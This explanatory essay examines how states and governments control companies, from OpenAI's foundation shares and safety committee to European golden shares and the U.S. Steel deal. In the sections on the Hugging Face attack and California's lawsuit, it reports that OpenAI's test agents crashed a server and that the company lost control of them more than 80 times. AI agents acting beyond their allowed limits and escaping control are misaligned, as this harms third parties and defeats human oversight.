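A charity has no shareholders to sue its directors if they neglect its purpose, so American states give their attorneys general that job. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in that state, even if the charity is incorporated elsewhere, and OpenAI is headquartered in San Francisco. Each official could ask a court to stop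 a charity from abandoning its mission or giving up its assets for less than they are worth, but neither could license an AI model.

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that criticised the restructuring, says the plan called for an ordinary public benefit corporation and a separate charity with no explicit role in AI safety. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review in October 2024, and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to help. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, ran his own investigation.

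Under pressure from both states, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. Opponents had also petitioned Bonta to intervene. OpenAI (2025) replied in a letter to him that it fully complied with the law, but did not address the argument over how far California's authority extends to a Delaware corporation.

OpenAI and California signed a memorandum of understanding on 27 October, and Delaware issued a "statement of no objection" the next day. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new for-profit company, a stake worth $130 billion (KPBS, 2025).

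### The foundation's special shares

The foundation can choose the company's board, which a 26% stake would not normally allow, because it also holds a special class of shares called Class N. (Anthropic's Class N stock is unrelated and carries almost no votes.) Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), only the foundation's board can appoint the company's directors. The foundation's board can also remove them, though neither state's document describes that power as exclusive.

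The company needs the foundation's written consent to do any of the following:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines
- change its mission
- sell itself or its material assets
- issue more Class N stock
- create other shares that vote on directors, with an exception for some Class B stock
- amend its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of the Class N stock

These consent rights amount to a golden share, and the last one protects the veto itself. However, the foundation's board can give up the Class N stock, and the foundation would then lose both its vetoes and its right to appoint directors.

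### The Safety and Security Committee

Golden shares usually protect a company's ownership or location. OpenAI's arrangement also covers its products. The Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board reviews how the company develops and deploys models. It can require more safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk limits. The memorandum also requires a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

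The freedom to go beyond the company's limits matters because those limits have gaps. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, dates from April 2025. Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out in September that the framework contained no safeguards for models with "critical" abilities, although OpenAI had by then rated its Astra model critical for hacking. The company had promised in August to update the policy.

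The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend every meeting of its board and the board's committees. He receives the same regular information as the directors, and any further information they get about safety and security. This makes him a board observer with unusually broad rights, since many observers have no right to attend committee meetings. He also has more influence than the observers the US Treasury sent to banks, because his committee can act on what he hears. But he serves the foundation and has no duty to report to either state.

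On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' interests, which directors of a public benefit corporation normally also weigh. An investor who lost money because of a delayed release would therefore find it hard to argue that the directors should have put profits first. But neither state's document defines a safety question, so a decision about how much computing power to spend on monitoring AI agents, for example, could count as one or as an ordinary budget matter.

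### What the states can do themselves

Both attorneys general get 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a reduction in the foundation's Class N rights. California also gets notice before either organisation moves its headquarters out of the state. The 21 days do not start until California has all the material facts, and the foundation must pay for any experts California's attorney general hires to review the change. Surrendering the Class N stock is not explicitly listed, but would probably count as a change of control.

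Notice gives a state much less power than a veto. If the foundation planned to approve a merger, Bonta would have three weeks to persuade it to refuse. If he failed, he would have to ask a judge to intervene. Neither state has a right to advance notice of OpenAI's model releases.

| Power | Who holds it | Closest instrument | What the states get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint and remove the company's directors | The foundation | Control through a special class of shares | Notice before the foundation agrees to reduce this right |
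| Refuse listed corporate changes | The foundation | Golden share | Notice before the foundation consents to the most important ones |
| Halt the release of a model | The Safety and Security Committee | Golden share, extended to products | Notice to California before a material change in the committee's authority |
| Attend the company's board meetings | The committee's chair | Board observer | No access of their own |

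The company's senior staff must also be available to meet California officials every three months, and members of one of the foundation's committees must be available to meet them twice a year. OpenAI agreed to provide "timely information" about its operations for these meetings.

Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the deal as largely preserving the existing arrangement. This is fair, since the nonprofit already controlled the company and the committee had received its authority in September 2024. The attorneys general mainly stopped OpenAI from dismantling these controls and made them harder to remove later.

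### Two requests for delay

In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. He said that other models had come out later than planned because the committee wanted more information, and that nobody had objected. OpenAI has not explained which models these were or what worried the committee, so the testimony shows that the company will accept a delay, but not whether the committee would win a serious dispute.

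The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 happened during testing, so a power to halt releases could not have prevented it. The committee's approval right may extend to tests, because its remit includes model development, but OpenAI has not published the contract that defines this right.

OpenAI made decisions that the committee had reason to question. On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by the agents to the test but advised that they did not need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later the company resumed its hacking tests. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had not disclosed by September whether anyone told the committee about these events at the time. METR's investigation does not show this either, because it did not cover the company's response. OpenAI did later have the committee oversee the company's own investigation.

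### California's lawsuit

Both attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI after the attack. Bonta opened an investigation in September and had served California's subpoena by early October, according to *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball). *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported Delaware's subpoena on 2 November.

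California Attorney General Bonta sued both OpenAI and its foundation on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI lacked proper safeguards and monitoring when it tested models it knew to be dangerous, misled the public about its precautions, and admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. Bonta now accuses the company of putting growth first, a year after *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) promised that the concessions would ensure "safety will be prioritized".

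The laws cited at the head of the complaint concern unfair competition and public nuisance, and Bonta could have used them against a company that no charity controlled. States without such an agreement also pressured OpenAI. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* describes a letter of 3 August in which 15 attorneys general, led by Iowa's, demanded that OpenAI stop certain hacking tests until it showed that it could run them responsibly. Alabama later issued its own subpoena.

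The agreement does not seem to have given California much information either. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered Bonta's subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If that is accurate, the regular meetings had not provided the missing information. A court order could give California more influence over OpenAI's tests than anything in the memorandum, but Bonta would first have to win the case.

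### What a public listing would change

OpenAI filed confidentially for a public listing in June 2026. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reported that 42 attorneys general were investigating the company within days, over user safety, data practices and child protection. In September Altman ruled out a listing that year because of concerns about AI safety, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (Revell, 2026). By December the company was aiming for the first half of 2027 (*OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, EconoTimes, 2026).

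No term of the memorandum expires when the company lists its shares. The foundation keeps its powers as long as it holds the Class N stock, and reducing them to suit new investors would require its consent and 21 days' notice to the states. The committee's approval right is less certain because it depends on the unpublished contract. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the foundation's and committee's powers would survive a listing.

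A stock market listing could make the committee more reluctant to use its power, even if the legal terms stayed the same. If the committee held back an important model, the share price might fall the same day. That would reduce the value of the foundation's stake in the company, which was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026 and is meant to pay for the foundation's charitable work. This conflict of interest would remain even if the foundation and the company had no directors in common.

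### The dispute over shared directors

Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The agreements gave OpenAI a year to have a second director, besides Kolter, who serves only on the foundation's board. OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Any safety committee member other than Kolter or Christiano must therefore also be a director of the company that the committee oversees.

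Critics add that many directors have business ties to OpenAI. Two directors who joined both boards in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the deal's first year, puts Altman's personal stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the company.

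Weissman's claim was too strong even then, since the nonprofit's board had dismissed Altman in 2023, though he returned within days. Kolter's two requests for delay are further evidence against it. Sharing directors also has a practical case, which Neowin described as avoiding fragmented governance, and people who sit on the company's board know more about its plans. On safety questions, the law requires them to put the mission first on both boards. But they also help decide what counts as a safety question, and an outsider would struggle to prove that money had influenced them.

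The foundation's lack of staff may be a bigger problem. The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works full-time on helping them oversee the company. The foundation could fix this, because the company must supply the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board settles disagreements about what is reasonable. But Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk case that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". Directors who see the foundation that way are unlikely to ask for a large oversight team.

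The states are also poorly equipped to judge whether a model is safe, which is far from the usual work of lawyers who supervise charities. Under the memorandum, they can hire experts at the foundation's expense, but only for corporate changes that require 21 days' notice. For a dangerous test or a disputed release, they have to find and pay their own experts. Extending the right to serious safety incidents would be a simple improvement.

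In May, more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked Bonta to revisit the deal in light of evidence from the Musk trial (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). He cannot cancel the memorandum alone, because ending it requires both parties' written consent. But his promise not to object depended on OpenAI having given him all the material facts, so proof that it withheld any could let him reopen the matter.

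### Anthropic's private alternative

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a role similar to the OpenAI Foundation's, but no state is party to the arrangement. The trust cannot halt a release itself, as OpenAI's committee can, so it would have to work through the majority of directors it elects. Its trustees have no financial interest, so they are freer than the foundation to support a costly delay. But the founders and employees may be able to overrule the trust, and no attorney general has a contractual right to 21 days' warning. Anthropic has been a for-profit company from the start, so when it designed the trust, no state had a charity to protect.

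## Golden shares in Europe and the court rulings against them

California and Delaware had to bargain with a company that was already private. British ministers were in a stronger position in the 1980s, because the state still owned the companies and could write vetoes into their charters before selling them. Other European governments kept similar rights over the companies they sold. From 2000, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against most of the rights it reviewed.

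### How the British golden share worked

Shareholders in a British company can normally change its charter, called the articles of association, with three-quarters of the votes cast. When ministers sold a company, they kept one extra share, usually with a face value of £1. The articles listed certain rules, including the clause setting out the rights of this share's holder, that nobody could change without the holder's written consent.

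The rule that a golden share usually protected stopped any person or group from holding 15% or more of the votes. The government could attend and speak at shareholders' meetings but could not vote (Bortolotti and Faccio, 2008, *Government Control of Privatized Firms*). This basic kind of golden share only kept the company from being bought.

Many of these shares had an expiry date. For five years, they protected the 12 regional electricity companies and ten water companies that the government sold in 1989 and 1990, so that the companies could establish themselves before facing hostile bids. In a few strategically important companies, the government's rights were wider and had no fixed end.

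By 2000 the British government held less than 10% of the votes in every privatised company that Bortolotti and Faccio studied, but had golden shares in 85% of them. Governments in continental Europe more often kept large blocks of ordinary shares. Some also took much stronger special rights than Britain did. At the French defence electronics company Thomson-CSF, a government representative on the board could veto any resolution.

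### Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems

The British government sold its remaining shares in British Aerospace, now BAE Systems, in 1985 and the engine maker Rolls-Royce in 1987. It still holds a golden share in both companies, which are central to Britain's defence. Their articles of association limit foreign ownership and require some of their leaders to be British.

These limits used to be stricter. Until 2002, foreigners together could own no more than 49.5% of Rolls-Royce, and three-quarters of its directors had to be British. Rolls-Royce's *Foreign Shareholding Limit* (2002) announced that the government had agreed to drop the overall limit and accept a simple majority of British directors. Ministers also removed the same overall limit at BAE.

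The articles of Rolls-Royce (2022) still provide for one special share of £1, which carries no votes, and contain sections on British control and the nationality of directors. BAE Systems also has a single special share of £1, and must have a British majority on its board and a British chief executive. Both companies retain a separate limit that prevents any single foreign shareholder from holding more than 15% of the votes.

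Foreign investors can therefore together own most of either company, but none can take it over without the government's consent. The golden share does not let ministers choose which engines Rolls-Royce develops or when it sells them. The government influences those decisions mainly as a customer and through export licences.

### Britoil, Jaguar and National Power

Two takeover bids in the late 1980s tested whether ministers would use their power. The first was for Britoil, a North Sea oil company based in Glasgow. Unlike a standard golden share, the one in Britoil let the government cast more votes than all the other shareholders combined if anyone gained control of the company.

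BP began buying Britoil shares in December 1987, and the government at first indicated that it would use the special votes attached to its golden share to keep BP from taking control. In February 1988 it let the takeover proceed after BP gave assurances about jobs, spending and keeping a headquarters in Scotland. The golden share gave ministers leverage to obtain these assurances, though it did not keep Britoil independent.

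The British government's golden share in Jaguar barred any shareholder from owning more than 15% of the carmaker until the end of 1990. Jaguar's managers were relying on that protection while they negotiated a partnership with General Motors. On 31 October 1989 the trade secretary, Nicholas Ridley, announced that he would not block the removal of the limit if shareholders voted for it. Two days later Jaguar's board accepted a £1.6 billion offer from Ford.

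Ministers were sometimes willing to block a takeover. In May 1996 they made clear that they would use the golden share in National Power, an electricity generator, to stop a possible bid by the American utility Southern Company. They had let Southern buy SWEB, a regional electricity company, the year before. Bidders could not predict the government's decision from the articles of association of any of these companies, because the articles set no criteria for when ministers should consent or refuse.

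### Why the EU's Court of Justice objected

EU law protects the free movement of capital, which includes the freedom to buy shares in a company in another member state. The European Commission argued that golden shares interfered with this freedom and took several governments to court. It won its first case, against Italy, in 2000.

Some of the rights openly discriminated against foreigners. Most applied to every investor, but the Court reasoned that these still restricted the movement of capital between countries, because a company from another member state would be less willing to buy a large stake if a minister could refuse the purchase or later overrule the new owner. Oxera's *Special rights of public authorities in privatised EU companies* (2005), a study for the Commission, adds that small investors lose too. They would never reach a 15% limit themselves, but they miss out on the high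 price that a bidder would have paid for their shares.

A government could still defend its golden share by showing that the share protected public security or another important public interest, and that the powers it carried went no further than necessary. Investors also had to be able to tell in advance when the government might use those powers, and to challenge its decisions in court.

On 4 June 2002 the European Court of Justice applied this reasoning to three countries. Portugal had capped foreign holdings in some privatised companies and required approval for anyone to buy more than 10%. According to the Court, the companies were in banking, insurance, energy and transport. In 2000 the government had used its approval power to refuse a bid for the cement maker Cimpor. Portugal wanted to protect its financial interests, but the Court does not accept purely economic aims as a reason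 to restrict investment.

France had a better reason for its golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine, which was to protect fuel supplies in a crisis. The Court accepted this as a legitimate aim. Any holding above a tenth, a fifth or a third of the company needed the economy minister's approval, and the minister could oppose the sale of the company's controlling stakes in four subsidiaries (Mondaq, 2002). But the decree did not specify what would justify a refusal. France lost because the power was imprecise and left the minister with wide discretion, according to European Sources Online's *European Court of Justice rules on ‘golden shares’* (2002). Belgium won its case, and the reasons are useful to anyone drafting a veto.

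The next year Britain lost a case about BAA, which owned Heathrow and six other British airports. BAA's articles capped each shareholder's holding at 15% and required the government's consent for major decisions, such as selling certain airports. Britain argued that these were private arrangements under ordinary company law, which investors accepted when they bought the shares. It did not try to show that they served a public interest. The Court ruled that the government had acted as a public authority, because it had approved the articles under the law that privatised BAA, so the rules on capital applied even though the government's powers were written into the company's articles.

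The government gave up the golden share in October 2003, and BAA removed the 15% limit in July 2004. A group led by the Spanish company Ferrovial bought BAA in 2006.

Spain lost a case on the same day as Britain, over laws that required official approval for mergers and other large decisions at former state companies. According to Davies, the *Financial Times* summed up the message to governments as "Let go". Davies saw little chance that the Commission would challenge the golden shares in defence companies such as Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems. EU law gives governments more freedom to protect arms production, which helps explain why those two golden shares outlasted BAA's.

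In *Commission of the European Communities v Kingdom of the Netherlands* (2006), the European Court of Justice also ruled against Dutch special shares in the telephone company KPN and the postal company TPG. The companies needed the state's prior approval for certain important management decisions, which at KPN included issuing shares, merging and some decisions on dividends. The ruling confirmed that a veto over management decisions can breach EU law even if it does not limit who may own the company.

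### What saved the Belgian golden shares

Belgium held golden shares in Distrigaz, a gas supplier, and SNTC, which ran pipelines. Each company had to notify the energy minister before it sold its strategic infrastructure, used it as security for a loan or changed its purpose. The minister could object if the plan threatened the national interest in energy. The minister could also place two government representatives on the board. These representatives could ask for a decision to be annulled if it conflicted with national energy policy.

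The Court accepted that keeping a minimum supply of gas in a crisis was a matter of public security, as it had accepted France's similar argument about oil. The difference lay in how the Belgian right worked:

- It covered decisions about specific assets, mainly the supply networks.
- The company did not need permission. It made its decision, and the minister had to take the initiative to oppose it.
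- The minister had to act within strict time limits.
- The minister had to give formal reasons, based on a threat to energy policy.
- A court could review the objection.

The company had to give notice of an asset sale beforehand, so lawyers' common description of this as an objection after the event is accurate only for board decisions. The important point for the Court was that the company could proceed if the minister said nothing.

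Two invented vetoes over an AI developer show how the conditions work. Under the first, a minister may block "any decision contrary to the national interest". Under the second, the minister may object if the company plans to transfer the weights of its most capable models to a foreign-controlled buyer. (Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.)

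| Condition | Vague veto | Precise veto |
|---|---|---|
| Listed assets | None; it covers every decision | Weights of models above a stated level of training computation |
| Objection instead of permission | Unclear, so a cautious company would ask before acting | The company gives notice and may proceed if it hears nothing |
| Short deadline | None | 30 days from receiving the full facts |
| Stated reasons | None required | A written finding that this buyer would endanger public security |
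| Review by a court | Possible, but the judge has no standard to apply | The judge can check the asset, the deadline and the evidence |

The vague veto would almost certainly fail in the EU, for the same reason France's did. The precise one would have a good chance of surviving, provided the government could show a real danger and had no milder way to prevent it.

A precise veto is easier to avoid, however. A company could keep its weights but give the foreign buyer almost unlimited use of the model over the internet, which the veto does not mention. A government could add new items to the list, but usually only in response to something that had already happened.

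A veto over releasing a dangerous model would be harder to draft without an agreed measure of danger. The drafter could instead list specific test results that would justify a veto, such as evidence that the model can help someone make a biological weapon. A short deadline, such as thirty days, would then help only if officials already knew the model well, perhaps through evaluators inside the company.

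The Belgian conditions are worth copying even in countries that EU law does not bind, such as the United States, which took a golden share in U.S. Steel in 2025, and Britain, which has left the EU. They give a company some protection against a minister who wants to use a security power to settle a political quarrel, and they let investors estimate how often the government will intervene.

### Volkswagen

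Germany's special rights over Volkswagen came from a 1960 law, not a special share. The law capped every shareholder's votes at 20%. It also required a majority of more than 80% for major decisions, where German company law normally requires 75%. The state of Lower Saxony owned about 20% of the company, so it could block those decisions, and no other shareholder could have more votes. The federal government and Lower Saxony could each appoint two members of the supervisory board as long as they owned shares.

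In October 2007 the Court ruled against the appointment rights and against the combination of the cap with the 80% rule. Germany argued that the law protected workers and small shareholders, but it could not explain why protecting them required these particular rights.

Germany then repealed the cap and the appointment rights but kept the 80% rule. The Commission went back to court and asked for fines. It lost in October 2013, because in the earlier judgment the Court had found the 80% rule unlawful only in combination with the cap. The Court decided that Germany had complied with that judgment, but did not rule on whether the 80% rule would be lawful by itself.

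Lower Saxony has therefore kept its power to block major decisions at Volkswagen. Unlike the holder of a £1 share, it has a lot of money at stake. Any other investor with a fifth of the votes can now block the same decisions.

### From golden shares to "golden power" laws

After these rulings, governments began to replace rights over particular companies with general laws. Italy's is the best-known example. In 2009 the Court found Italy's rules for using its special rights too vague (discussed in *Recent golden share cases in the jurisprudence of the Court of Justice*). In March 2012 Italy adopted a new system, which Italians call "golden power".

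Unlike a golden share, which applies to one company that the state used to own, Italy's law applies to any company with strategic assets or activities in certain sectors, even if the state never owned a share in it. The law first covered defence, energy, transport and communications. In 2017 Italy extended it to advanced technology, including AI, robotics and semiconductors.

A company or its buyer must notify the Italian government of plans such as a takeover, a merger, a sale of strategic assets or a move abroad. The government normally has 45 days to approve the plan, attach conditions or block it. If it does nothing, the plan can proceed. The parties can challenge the decision in an administrative court. Italy thus adopted several of the Belgian conditions, although its rules cover far more sectors than the Belgian ones, which applied to gas pipelines. The government received about 600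 notifications in 2022 and blocked only a handful of deals.

Several of the known vetoes protected chip technology. In March 2021 Italy stopped a Chinese company from buying 70% of LPE, which makes chipmaking equipment. Later that year it blocked the American chip-equipment maker Applied Materials from selling an Italian business to a Chinese buyer.

Italy can also use the law to change how a company is run. In 2023 it restricted the influence of the Chinese state company Sinochem, the largest shareholder in the tyre maker Pirelli, partly because Pirelli's tyres can contain sensors that collect data. The government took the choice of chief executive away from Sinochem and required a four-fifths majority of the board for some decisions. It did this without a golden share or a seat on the board.

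In January 2022 Britain introduced a similar law that requires buyers to report some acquisitions in 17 sectors, including AI and advanced materials. That November the government ordered Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, to sell at least 86% of a semiconductor factory in Newport, Wales. Nexperia had bought full control of the factory the year before.

The Dutch government went further with Nexperia itself in the autumn of 2025, when it used a 1952 emergency supply law to take the power to block or reverse the company's decisions for up to a year. China responded by restricting exports of Nexperia's chips, and carmakers in several countries began to run short. The Dutch minister suspended the order in November. The episode shows that when a government takes a veto over a company with operations or customers abroad, another government can retaliate.

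These laws mostly concern who owns a company and what happens to its assets. They could help a government stop a foreign buyer from acquiring an AI developer, but they generally wouldn't cover an ordinary decision to train or release a model.

The Court's old test still applies inside the EU. In 2023 it ruled that Hungary could not stop a foreign-owned company in an EU business group from buying a gravel quarry, because local supplies of construction gravel were not important enough to justify the restriction. In April 2025 Italy used its golden power law to attach conditions to the bank UniCredit's bid for a rival, Banco BPM. An Italian court struck down some of the conditions in July, and UniCredit withdrew its bid. In November the Commission opened proceedings against Italy over its use of the law in banking.

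### What golden shares cost investors

A golden share can lower a company's value in two ways. It can prevent a takeover, which deprives shareholders of a high offer and may let managers become complacent. It can also allow ministers to interfere in the company's decisions, or make investors worry that they will.

The evidence for the first effect is strong. Oxera studied the British electricity and water companies whose golden shares expired in 1995. Within two years, all but one of the 12 electricity companies had merged or found a buyer, often an American one. The water companies attracted fewer bids, although the first came only two months after their golden shares expired. Smaller water companies without golden shares had been open to takeovers from the beginning.

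The electricity companies' share prices rose when the first bidder appeared. They did not rise on the day the golden shares expired, because investors had known the date for years. On 14 December 1994 the conglomerate Trafalgar House announced that it might bid for Northern Electric once the golden share ended. Adjusted for the movement of the whole market, Northern Electric's shares rose by 10% that day, and those of the other 11 companies by an average of 6.6%. When a French company bid for Northumbrian Water the following March, Northumbrian Water's shares rose by 18% in a day.

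These figures measure what shareholders expected to gain from takeovers, not the benefit to the country. Some of the gain may have come from better management or lower costs, but some may have come from buyers overpaying or companies overcharging their captive customers. In March 1995 the electricity regulator announced that he was considering tighter price controls, and the sector's shares fell by about 16% relative to the market in one day. *The Times* credited Trafalgar's bid with exposing how profitable Northern Electric was.

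It is less clear whether golden shares make companies perform worse. The result least favourable to golden shares comes from Boardman and Laurin (2000), as summarised by Oxera. They studied 99 companies privatised in several countries between 1980 and 1995. After allowing for industry, country, the size of the sale and other factors, they estimated that a golden share reduced three-year shareholder returns by 53 to 62 percentage points.

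An effect that large is hard to believe, because investors could read about the golden share before they bought. They should have paid less at the start and earned normal returns afterwards. The paper suggests that uncertainty about how governments would use the shares held prices down. But British electricity and water companies, which had golden shares, were among the best performers in the sample, with average three-year returns of 116% and 76%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how well the statistical analysis separates the effect of having a golden share from the effect of being a utility.

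*Reluctant privatization* (Bortolotti and Faccio, 2006) reached a different result. It compared 141 privatised companies in developed countries with private companies, mostly from the same country and industry and of similar size, between 1996 and 2000. Information on golden shares was available for 104 of the privatised companies. Those with special government powers did not have a significantly lower stock market value relative to book value. Companies in which the state kept more votes were valued somewhat higher relative to their private counterparts.

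That second finding is not good evidence that governments improve companies. Bortolotti and Faccio think the most likely explanation is that investors expected the state to rescue the companies. About 14% of the companies still under government control received a bailout during those years, compared with 6.5% of the others. If so, taxpayers were paying for the higher share price. A government that holds only a golden share has less reason to rescue a company, because it has little money invested.

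Their later paper, *Government Control of Privatized Firms*, examines how common state control was but does not test its effect on value. At the end of 2000, governments were the largest shareholder or held a golden share in 62.4% of the same 141 companies.

Oxera also examined six companies in detail: Cimpor, Volkswagen, KPN, BAA, Portugal Telecom and the Spanish oil company Repsol. It compared their performance from 1995 onward with that of similar firms abroad. Four did worse than their counterparts on at least some measures, particularly output per employee. KPN's output per employee, for example, averaged about €230,000 a year, against €330,000 at the telephone companies it was compared with. Cimpor and BAA did better than their counterparts.

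Six companies are too few to settle the question, and the comparisons were poor. Several of the airports that Oxera compared with BAA still had large state shareholdings, which could have made BAA look good. Oxera called the results inconclusive. It also found no consistent rise in share prices when the Commission or the Court acted against a golden share, though investors had probably expected those decisions.

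Critics of public stakes in AI companies often cite the European record. It supports their claim that a veto over takeovers prevents takeovers and costs shareholders money when a bidder would have paid well. The evidence that a golden share makes a company less productive is much weaker, and there is almost no evidence about a veto limited to a few safety decisions, because nobody in these studies held one.

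None of the studies measured the public benefits, such as secure fuel supplies or control over defence technology. Oxera accepted that a government might need a say over particular decisions that could endanger these benefits, but saw little reason to block takeovers of utilities outright. It suggested that an independent regulator could often protect them more openly and with less harm to investors.

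## The United States government's golden share in U.S. Steel

The US government got its golden share in U.S. Steel in June 2025 because a Japanese company, Nippon Steel, needed its permission to buy the steelmaker. British ministers had written golden shares into the charters of companies that the state owned and was about to sell, but the US government had never owned U.S. Steel.

### How the purchase was blocked and then allowed

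In December 2023 Nippon Steel offered $55 a share, or nearly $15 billion, for U.S. Steel. That was 40% above the market price and almost 60% more than an American rival, Cleveland-Cliffs, had offered that summer. Shareholders approved the sale by a large majority. The United Steelworkers union wanted an American owner, and during the 2024 election campaign Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Donald Trump all opposed the deal.

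The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies, examines foreign purchases of American businesses for risks to national security. Its powers come from section 721 of the Defense Production Act. If it finds a risk, it can allow the purchase with conditions, often by signing a national security agreement with the companies. It can also refer the case to the president, who can prohibit the purchase.

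The agencies disagreed about U.S. Steel and referred the case to President Biden, who blocked the purchase on 3 January 2025. The companies sued, alleging that the decision was political and violated their constitutional rights, according to the law firm Cravath. In April President Trump ordered CFIUS to start a new review of the deal. The White House's *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation*, an order of 13 June, kept Biden's prohibition but allowed Nippon to buy the company if both companies signed a national security agreement that matched the government's draft and continued to comply with it. They signed the same day, and the sale closed on 18 June.

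Nippon had little chance of getting better terms from a judge. Under section 721, courts cannot review a president's finding that a purchase threatens national security. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that the government must inform companies of its action, show them the unclassified evidence and let them respond. But the president can still reach the same conclusion after hearing the response. *Tools of Statecraft* (2026), an article in the *Harvard Law Review*, concludes that a legal challenge to the golden share would probably fail.

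### Decisions that need consent

The national security agreement is confidential, but the companies published a summary. They promised to invest about $11 billion by 2028, according to U.S. Steel's *Form 8-K* (2025). They also agreed that American citizens would hold the key management posts and most of the board seats.

U.S. Steel's charter is public. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* (2025) reproduces the version filed in June 2025, which lists the decisions that need the government's written consent:

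| Decision that needs consent | Time limit or exception |
|---|---|
| Changing the charter | Changes that the national security agreement provides for |
| Changing the company's name, moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh or reincorporating abroad | None |
| Reducing or delaying the promised investment | Depends on the company getting permits quickly |
| Closing, idling or selling the Granite City plant in Illinois | Until 18 June 2027; temporary idling and emergencies exempt |
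| Closing, idling or selling any other production site | Until 18 June 2035; same exemptions |
| Cutting employees' base salaries | Until 18 June 2030 |
| Charging less than 85% of a market price index, averaged over six months | None |
| Rejecting official recommendations on trade cases | None |
| Making a large purchase of an American business that competes with U.S. Steel or its suppliers | None |
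| Taking direct financial aid from the Japanese government | Commercial loans and research in Japan exempt |
| Making major changes to where it gets raw materials and steel | Changes meant to benefit the company or its customers exempt |

The charter sets a minimum price and, for five years, protects salaries from cuts. Managers can otherwise set prices and pay as they like, so Techdirt overstates these terms when it describes them as a veto over pricing and executive pay.

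S&P Global reported that the companies' summary also includes a veto over moving production or jobs out of the United States. The June charter does not list this veto. It may come from the confidential agreement or from a newer version of the charter that the company had adopted by November 2025.

Any listed action the company takes without consent is void from the start. For example, if U.S. Steel sold a protected plant without asking, the government could argue that the sale had never taken effect. The golden share has no expiry date, although its protection for plants and salaries expires.

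### Who holds the power

The June charter requires the written consent of "Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee" whenever Trump is president. At any other time, the Treasury and Commerce departments hold this power. A later president therefore has no direct role, which contradicts the White House's statement to Spotlight PA (2025), a Pennsylvania news organisation, that the share belonged to "whoever the president is".

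In his *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025), dated 20 November, Trump delegated most of the work of exercising the golden share. He authorised William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, to give or refuse consent. He also appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, as the one director the share allows him to choose. Both men keep these roles while they work for the government, unless Trump decides otherwise.

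The companies had said this seat was for an "independent director". Shapiro may be independent of Nippon, but he works for the same department as the official who exercises the veto. The directors the US Treasury chose for rescued banks, by contrast, came from outside government. Shapiro can tell Kimmitt's department what the board is planning only if the company's confidentiality rules allow it, and those rules are not public.

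The government also has some influence over other directors. CFIUS can object to certain candidates, and the board has a Government Security Committee, according to *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025).

### The threat over Granite City

In September 2025, less than three months after the sale closed, U.S. Steel told about 800 workers at Granite City that the plant would stop processing steel slabs in November, though it planned to keep paying them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned the chief executive, David Burritt, that the administration would not allow the stoppage, according to AIST's *Trump Uses ‘Golden Share’ to Halt U. S. Steel Granite City Shutdown* (2025). On 19 September the company reversed its decision and promised to supply the plant with slabs "indefinitely". A spokesperson said the aim had been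 "to maintain flexibility", according to Cowden's *USS to continue production at Granite City after 'golden share' pressure* (2025).

In a statement quoted by Transport Topics, the White House described an intervention "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority". By that account, U.S. Steel gave way before anyone formally refused consent. Many other accounts, including *Tools of Statecraft*, describe the episode as the first use of the veto.

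The charter allows temporary idling, and U.S. Steel could have argued that a plant with a paid workforce was only temporarily idle. A formal veto might have led to a lawsuit over this question, but the threat left it unanswered. By giving way, the company avoided a fight with an administration that also sets tariffs on its foreign competitors.

### Wage talks and new investment in 2026

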